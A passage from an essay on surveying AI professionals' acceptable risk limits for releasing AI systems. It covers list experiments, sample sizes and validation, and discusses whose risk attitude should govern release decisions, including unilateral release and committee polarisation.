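Anonymity matters too. Nearly a quarter of the signatories in July (267) had withheld their names, and 18 of GovAI's 51 respondents did not agree to be listed publicly. AIWI, a non-profit that works on protection for AI employees, takes extensive precautions in its anonymous survey of staff at frontier laboratories. It doesn't record IP addresses, makes every question optional (including the employer's name), stores contact details separately from answers, and advises people to use their own device and network.

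Someone still has to check that an anonymous respondent works at a laboratory. AIWI relies on how it recruits people, on trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and on a search for contradictory answers. AIWI promises on its page to collect no metadata, but it also describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee might well notice this, so a study's privacy promises should be short and exactly true.

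### Answers meant for an audience

Anonymity doesn't guarantee honesty, because people may misreport in order to think well of themselves. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question's sensitivity leads respondents to misreport only when four conditions hold. Respondents must have in mind someone who might judge their answer, think this person could find out or guess what they said, think they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. That person can be the respondent herself.

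Employees of an AI company can easily meet all four. A product manager may think that her boss wants confidence, while a safety evaluator may think that her colleagues admire caution. If each group leans towards the answer it thinks is expected, the average across both could be about right even though the difference between them is badly exaggerated. Some respondents may also answer strategically because they expect regulators to read the results. AIWI tells people that it won't rank companies, so they gain nothing by making their employer look good or bad. A study of risk attitudes could make and keep the same promise.

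The best-known technical remedy for dishonest answers is a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would release a system with a 1% chance of killing 100 people if a rival was about to overtake us." If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which people.

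This protection requires a much larger sample. Blair and colleagues calculate that, with 2,000 respondents, a typical list experiment has a standard error of 4.09 percentage points, compared with 1.10 for a direct question. The list experiment therefore needs about 14 times as many people to be equally precise. With 200 respondents, their formula gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 20% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from zero to 45%.

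A list experiment is worth using only if it removes more error than it adds. With 1,000 respondents, direct answers have to be off by more than 5.6 points (corrected from 5.5), according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. By the same formula, they have to be off by more than about 12.5 points with 200 respondents. Giving everyone two lists roughly halves the variance, which lowers that threshold to about 8.5 points.

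With a few hundred respondents, direct questions with convincing anonymity are probably a better choice than a list experiment. Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias in direct answers was typically below 10 percentage points. It averaged about 14 points in studies where researchers expected people to overstate their support for an authoritarian government. AI employees who fear their company are in a somewhat similar position, but they risk their jobs rather than prison. A list experiment also estimates only the share of a group that agrees with a statement, so it can't correct any individual's stated limit.

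### Real stakes

Researchers can't put patients at risk, but they can ask respondents to make choices about donations, which can have real consequences for other people. For example, a researcher could set aside $500 for a charity that prevents malaria. The respondent could hold back, which would leave the charity with $500, or "release", which would give it a 90% chance of $600 and a 10% chance of nothing, an average of $540. A risk-neutral respondent would release because the average is higher than $500. A respondent who weights the $600 by the square of its probability would value the gamble at 0.81 × $600 = $486 and hold back. With 200 respondents, carrying out the choice for one in ten would cost about $10,000.

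The researcher could also offer some respondents $100 for themselves if they release. If they released more often than respondents without the offer, the difference would reflect the effect of personal gain, although $100 is a weak substitute for stock options.

It is unclear how well choices about donations would predict decisions about dangerous products. People may see a charity missing out on a donation as quite different from someone being harmed. The method also can't handle very small probabilities, because a 1 in 10,000 accident would almost certainly never happen in a study of this size. The researcher can't simply adjust the hypothetical answers by a fixed amount either, because real payments made people more cautious in Holt and Laury's gambles but more willing to hurt others for money in an earlier comparison.

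### Respondents who don't believe the probability

An AI professional who reads a probability of "1 in 1,000" may privately replace it with her own figure, as participants in studies of other moral dilemmas have done. The researcher can look for this by comparing respondents' choices with the estimates they gave in the first part of the study. If respondents accept the stated probabilities, their own estimates should make no difference to their choices.

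Suppose the researcher adds ln(own estimate) to the model and finds a coefficient of −0.2, alongside −0.8 for the stated probability. Respondents then behave as though they gave their own belief a fifth of the weight. Someone who reads 1 in 1,000 but believes 1 in 10 would answer as if the chance were

e^(0.8·ln 0.001 + 0.2·ln 0.1) ≈ 0.0025

or about 1 in 400.

Another possible reading is that pessimists are also more cautious people. To tell the two apart, the researcher can return to a few cases at the end and ask how likely the respondent really thought the accident was. If she says 1 in 1,000, her general pessimism about AI hasn't affected her estimate for that case.

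Explaining where the number comes from would also help, for example by saying that the flaw is in a component with a long record of use in other products. Such an explanation works for hospital software but sounds absurd for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the study will measure limits for ordinary accidents better than for extreme ones. Dropping everyone who doubts the numbers would be worse than keeping them, because it would remove the people with the strongest views about AI.

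### Do the answers predict conduct?

Two careful studies have compared vignettes with real decisions, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with real votes in Switzerland. Until 2003, voters in some municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens, after reading a leaflet that described each applicant. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. In 2014 the researchers showed invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. The effects of the applicants' characteristics closely matched those in the real votes. In the best of five survey formats, which put two applicants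 side by side in a table, the effects were within 2 percentage points of the real ones on average.

Forster and Neugebauer found almost no match between employers' survey answers and how they treated applicants. They sent fictitious applications to 3,002 German employers offering apprenticeships, then surveyed the same employers eight weeks later about nearly identical applicants. A Turkish name reduced the chance of a real invitation by 7 percentage points, but the 480 employers who answered the survey treated Turkish and German names alike.

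Embarrassment about discrimination could explain that result, but the survey also failed to match real behavior on a less sensitive topic. Applicants who had dropped out of college did slightly better than others in real life (by 2.8 points, which could be chance) but 5 points worse in the survey. The match didn't improve when the researchers looked only at people who seemed honest or took their time, or when they compared exactly the same employers.

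The Swiss survey may have done better because the real decision resembled a survey. Voters read a short description and marked a ballot in secret. An employer who invites an applicant must spend time and money on an interview, and Forster and Neugebauer suspect that vignettes work better for decisions that take little time or money. Releasing an AI system is expensive and involves many people, so it looks more like hiring. Until someone has tested the proposed cases, the answers are best treated as evidence of what AI professionals think is right, which is what vignettes were designed to measure.

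Neither study shows whether the individuals who take risks in hypothetical choices also take them in real decisions, because the Swiss ballots were secret and each German employer received only one real application. To test individuals, the researcher could contact her respondents again after six months and identify them by a code that each of them had made up and kept. They would read four mock safety reports, much as the European drug assessors read mock dossiers. Each report would describe test results and trial incidents without stating an overall probability of harm. Respondents would estimate that probability themselves and then recommend releasing, limiting or delaying the system.

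Someone who estimates a 3% chance of harm should recommend against a full release if their limit is 1%, and support it if their limit is 5%. The researcher would first predict the recommendations from the estimates alone, and then add the limits from the survey. If the limits don't improve predictions for new reports, they are of little use for forecasting people's decisions. This could easily happen, since adding a risk questionnaire barely improved Avşar and colleagues' predictions of design choices.

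Evaluators' real recommendations would be a better test than their responses to mock reports, if an evaluation organisation agreed to share them. The organisation would have to record each evaluator's view before colleagues discussed the case and before anyone knew how the release had gone. But an evaluator may work on only a few releases a year, and her recommendation will also reflect her employer's interests. A study could use mock reports to collect enough decisions to analyse, then use a handful of real recommendations to check whether the results hold for actual releases.

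### How many people would it take?

The table below gives rough estimates of the smallest effects that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that each respondent sees twelve cases, and that half the respondents are developers and half are evaluators. Each figure is a multiple of the probability of harm, so 1.7 in the second column means that the wording has as large an effect as multiplying that probability by 1.7.

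| Respondents | Effect of the "action" wording | Gap between developers' and evaluators' limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The calculation assumes that b₁ is −1, that cases split respondents about 86 to 14 on average, that the wording coefficient varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, and that limits typically differ from the average by a factor of about seven. These values are guesses, and a pilot study would provide data to estimate them.

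GovAI's survey had about as many respondents as the first row. The national security survey had 111, slightly more than the second row. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes this group as very difficult to reach. With 100 AI professionals, the study could detect a wording effect equivalent to doubling the chance of harm, because every respondent answers both versions. It would probably miss a twofold difference between developers and evaluators, which would take about 300 people to detect. Comparing companies would take even more.

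Twelve cases are also too few to estimate any one person's limit precisely. If the estimate is 1%, the true limit could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. A company that wanted to know one executive's limit would have to ask her about many more cases.

Checking people's answers against their conduct is the most demanding part. If 100 people complete both the survey and the mock reports, the researcher could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.28 or stronger between the limits they give in the survey and their recommendations. In Frey and colleagues' data, the correlation between self-descriptions and risky habits was only 0.13. Detecting that would take about 460 people, which is more than the study might recruit.

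## Whose risk attitude should govern the decision?

Even if the proposed study worked perfectly, we would not learn from it whose risk attitude should govern the decision to release a system. It might find, for example, that developers would accept a 1% chance of a given harm, while the people who might suffer it would accept only 0.1%.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, illustrates the problem with a choice between two medical treatments. One is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A risk-neutral patient would take the gamble, but it also seems reasonable to accept the sure loss and avoid the risk of a much larger one. A doctor choosing for her could know the odds and that she values every year equally,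 and still not know which treatment to give her.

### The developer's claim

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers' own attitudes should have some influence. Their argument is about the risk attitudes built into AI agents. An agent can't answer morally for what it does, so the responsibility falls on the people who build, supervise and use it. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, in which an adult and a child rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, so the adult bears most of the blame. Developers who design and supervise an agent can share responsibility for its actions in a similar way, and they may face lawsuits or lose their customers' trust. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that an agent's design should respect the developer's risk attitude as well as the user's. (OpenAI funded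 their work.)

The developer's responsibility is even clearer when she decides whether to deploy a system, because she makes that choice herself. But responsibility is mainly a reason to take care, and it doesn't obviously entitle her to decide how much danger other people should face. A surgeon who would have to answer for a death may refuse an operation she considers too risky, but she may not operate on an unwilling patient because she is comfortable with the odds. By the same reasoning, a developer may hold back a system that the public would accept, but may not release one that the public would reject.

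The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious for other people than they would be for themselves, because the decision maker has to live with a disaster that happened on her watch. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* objects that if the choice of attitude belongs to the decision maker, it is unclear why she may be more cautious than they would be but never bolder. The surgeon example suggests an answer, since declining to help usually needs less permission than putting someone in danger. That answer relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and it is less convincing when many people will die without the system.

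The argument from responsibility also assumes that developers bear the responsibility. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted its test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, 0.2 seconds before the crash. Federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A company that can pass on the blame like this has a weaker claim to decide how much risk to take. It also has a motive to underestimate the danger, as people tend to do when the odds are ambiguous and they stand to profit.

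### The people exposed to the harm

An alternative is to let the people at risk set the limit. *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, from Philosophy and Medicine, describes Nicholas Makins's argument that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (Zhou, 2026), a student thesis about policymakers who regulate medical AI, goes further and argues that deferring to patients' risk attitudes is the only appropriate approach when those attitudes are known. A research project at Stockholm University makes the related claim that the strength of a person's right against a risk depends partly on her attitude to risk.

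Whether deference is required may depend on what a risk attitude is. Suppose a doctor gives a risky treatment to a cautious patient, who is lucky and loses no years of life. If she values safety for its own sake, the doctor has deprived her of something. If her caution is only a strategy for living longer, she has everything she wanted and the doctor has served her interests, although he may still have failed to respect her right to run her own life. Philosophers disagree about which description of caution is correct, and it would be hard to tell from people's choices.

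The simplest way to defer to the people at risk is to ask for their consent. This can work for patients who agree to use a medical system, but not for a pandemic or a cyberattack, which could harm anyone. If everybody had to agree, the most cautious person could block every release.

Scharding suggested in 2021 that a public risk is justifiable if the average risk attitude in the population would accept it. Suppose everyone values the toy release as its developers do, and 60% of people are risk-neutral while 40% square their probabilities. The risk-neutral group would accept a chance of harm up to about 1.96%, and the other group up to about 0.99%. Averaging risk functions across the population gives a limit of about 1.4%, so a release with a 1.2% chance of harm would pass even though 40% of the population would reject it.

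Even when everyone prefers the same option, respecting their different risk attitudes can conflict with choosing what is sure to turn out better, as Simon Blessenohl and others showed in 2020. Suppose Ann dislikes risk and weights a chance by its square, while Bob likes risk and weights it by its square root. Under one plan, Ann gets a sure 4 and a coin flip decides whether Bob gets 10 or 0. Under the other, Bob gets a sure 5 and the coin flip decides whether Ann gets 11 or 1. Both prefer the first plan. Ann values her gamble under the second plan at 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5, which is less than 4, and Bob values his under the first at about 7.1, which is more than 5. But however the coin lands, the higher and lower payoffs are each one unit larger under the second plan.

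This means that a public body can't always both give people the risks they want and choose the plan that is certain to have better results. It doesn't show that the body should ignore people's attitudes, but the experts who favoured including affected people on panels would still have to decide which of these two aims a panel should pursue.

### Caution when attitudes are unknown

Developers rarely know the attitudes of everyone they put at risk. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that decision-makers in this situation should lean towards caution. Her example is an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would slightly relieve a pulled muscle and do nothing for a spasm. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks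 you should choose ice for him, unless a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

Her rule is to assume that the other person has the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless you know otherwise. She doesn't think we treat other preferences this way. If you are buying someone ice cream and don't know which flavour he likes, learning that most people prefer chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate. But learning that most people would risk the heat doesn't justify applying it if a sizeable minority would refuse.

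Buchak defends the rule on the grounds that a decision maker owes people a justification when another choice would have left them better off, and owes a stronger one to those who end up badly off. For example, "You might have had a spasm" is a weak justification to give someone in agony. The decision maker also owes a justification to people who miss out on a cure, so following the rule doesn't mean considering only the worst case.

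The limit depends heavily on which risk attitudes count as "within reason". For the toy release, it is about 0.99% if squaring is the most cautious reasonable attitude, but about 0.66% if cubing is also reasonable. Buchak doesn't think anyone can say precisely which attitudes are reasonable.

Clatterbuck and colleagues question whether caution is the safer mistake. A financial planner who is more cautious than her client protects his savings but may cost him large gains, and he can reasonably complain about that too. They argue that treating the loss as more important than the missed gain already assumes a strong aversion to risk. Hecht's *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (2021) argues that choosing a risky option for someone else is sometimes permissible even when its average outcome is worse, and that this is easier to justify when that person is vulnerable and all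 the options are bad. A dying patient might be an example.

Cautious people also won't always want to withhold a system. Suppose patients have a 10% chance of dying without a medical AI system and a 6% chance with it, including the deaths it causes. If living and dying are the only outcomes that matter, even the most cautious patient wants the system. Now suppose the system also creates a 0.01% chance of death for people who will never use it. Those people have no selfish reason to accept that risk, whatever their attitude to risk. The two groups disagree because they face different risks, so choosing a risk attitude can't settle the disagreement.

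To compare groups, Buchak asks what people would choose if they were equally likely to turn out to be anyone in society and had the cautious default attitude. If that attitude is modelled by squaring probabilities, a benefit to the worse-off half of the population would count three times as much as the same benefit to the better-off half. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel objects that when results are uncertain, Buchak's approach can recommend choices that every rational individual would reject, or that are guaranteed to produce a worse distribution. This is a serious problem for applying her approach to AI releases, whose results are uncertain.

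### Should institutions be risk-neutral?

A person who makes one large bet has more reason to fear a loss than an institution that makes thousands, because the institution can expect its gains and losses to average out. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, for an average gain of $125 (they mistakenly give $250). Many people would refuse one such bet but accept 100. A single flip loses money half the time, while 100 flips together lose money only about 7% of the time.

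The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind made a related argument in 1970 that a government can spread the financial risk of a project over so many taxpayers that each person's share becomes negligible. This doesn't work for deaths, because a death can't be divided into small losses shared among many people.

Risks also need to be largely independent to average out. If a regulator approves 1,000 copies of the toy release, each with a 99% chance of +10 and a 1% chance of −500, the expected total is +4,900 whether or not the releases are independent, but the risks are very different in the two cases.

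| | Independent flaws | One flaw shared by all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | +4,900 | +4,900 |
| Chance of an overall loss | about 0.3% | 1% |
| Total if the shared flaw causes harm | does not apply | −500,000 |
| Value to someone who squares probabilities | about +4,000 | about −149 |

When the flaws are independent, even the risk-averse person approves the whole set of releases, so her attitude hardly matters. When the releases share one flaw, she rejects the set, just as she rejected the single release. Adding more releases would make the possible disaster larger without making it less likely. The regulator is then making one very large bet and must decide how much weight to give the worst outcome.

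AI systems often resemble the second column, since many products can depend on the same model. A disaster might also leave nobody able to benefit from later successes. An institution could therefore be roughly risk-neutral about scattered errors in a scheduling tool, but the same argument doesn't justify risk neutrality about a flaw that could kill thousands of people at once.

Another argument for risk neutrality doesn't depend on independence. *Rawls' veil of ignorance supports maximizing expected value*, an online forum post, compares an option that saves 400 of 500 people with a gamble that has a 90% chance of saving all 500 and a 10% chance of saving no one. If you didn't know which of the 500 you were, the first option would give you an 80% chance of surviving and the gamble 90%. Anyone who cares only about their own survival should therefore prefer the gamble, even though all 500 would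 share its outcome.

I find this persuasive in the case of 500 strangers, but less so for a whole country. People also care whether their families and communities survive, and a disaster that kills everyone destroys those too. A risk-neutral institution could account for this by assigning the shared disaster a much lower value, but it would then have to defend that value, which is no easier than defending an attitude to risk.

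### When any one developer can release

So far, a single decision maker has controlled the release. If several companies can build the same dangerous system, they may not need each other's permission. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this makes harmful actions more likely even if everyone involved wants what is best for the world. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of deploying a harmful system, the chance that at least one does is

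1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

In this model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would act by mistake about 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 58%. The estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic one determines whether the action is taken. If the developers all rely on the same evidence, their errors will tend to coincide and the effect will be smaller.

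Bostrom and colleagues consider people who disagree about the facts, but differences in risk attitude can cause the same problem. Suppose five companies agree that a system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the highest chances they would accept are 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 3%. The company that accepts up to 3% releases the system, exposing everyone else to a risk that the other four companies rejected.

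The remedies differ, however. Companies that disagree about the facts can share their test results. They can also become more cautious by asking how good the release would look if every other company had judged it harmful. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, points out that the original result depends on agents failing to make such a correction. But a company that agrees with the others about the danger and is more willing to accept it has no mistaken estimate to correct.

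A binding vote could work in both cases. If each of the five companies has an independent 10% chance of favouring the harmful release, the chance that at least three do is only about 0.9%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which asks people to act alone less often, for example by following the law or a majority vote. They admit it is hard to say who should vote. If only companies able to release the technology could vote, a company that considered it too dangerous to develop might be excluded, so the voters would be bolder than the industry as a whole. The people at risk would also have no vote.

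Vetoes create the opposite problem, because they can block good releases. If a good release needs five signatures and each signer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it will be blocked about 41% of the time. An industry could have both problems at once, with companies that require many signatures holding back useful systems and the boldest company releasing dangerous ones.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with elected policymakers and doctors, on how people handle such decisions. Participants generally acted too readily on their own information, although some held back because they did not want to be solely responsible for a bad outcome.

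Acting alone can also do good. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn problem, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that history offers little support for discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that a vote among a wider group might have supported Ellsberg. His example also seems a poor guide to releasing a dangerous AI model, since companies that hold back are not hiding information the public needs.

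### How discussion changes a committee

Several people at a company usually discuss a release before anyone approves it, and the discussion can change how much risk they accept. In 1961 James Stoner, a student at MIT, asked management students for the lowest chance of success at which they would advise someone to take a risk, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. After discussing the cases and reaching agreement, groups generally accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average beforehand, an effect psychologists called the risky shift.

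Later experiments found that groups became more cautious about some questions. More generally, discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, a pattern known as group polarisation. One explanation is that members mostly hear new arguments for the majority view. Another is that members want to show at least as much boldness or caution as the others, whichever the group admires.

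Robert Shupp and Arlington Williams reported in 2008 that groups of three playing for money were more cautious than individuals about lotteries with a low chance of winning, but less cautious about lotteries with a high chance. Most AI releases resemble the second kind, because they will probably go well. But losing a lottery cost the players only a little money, so these experiments can't show how a committee would treat a small chance of killing strangers.

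If group polarisation affects release decisions, a committee of product enthusiasts would accept more risk than its members had accepted privately, and a committee of safety specialists would accept less. A company could check for this by asking each member before the meeting to write down the highest risk they would accept, then comparing those limits with the risk the committee approves.
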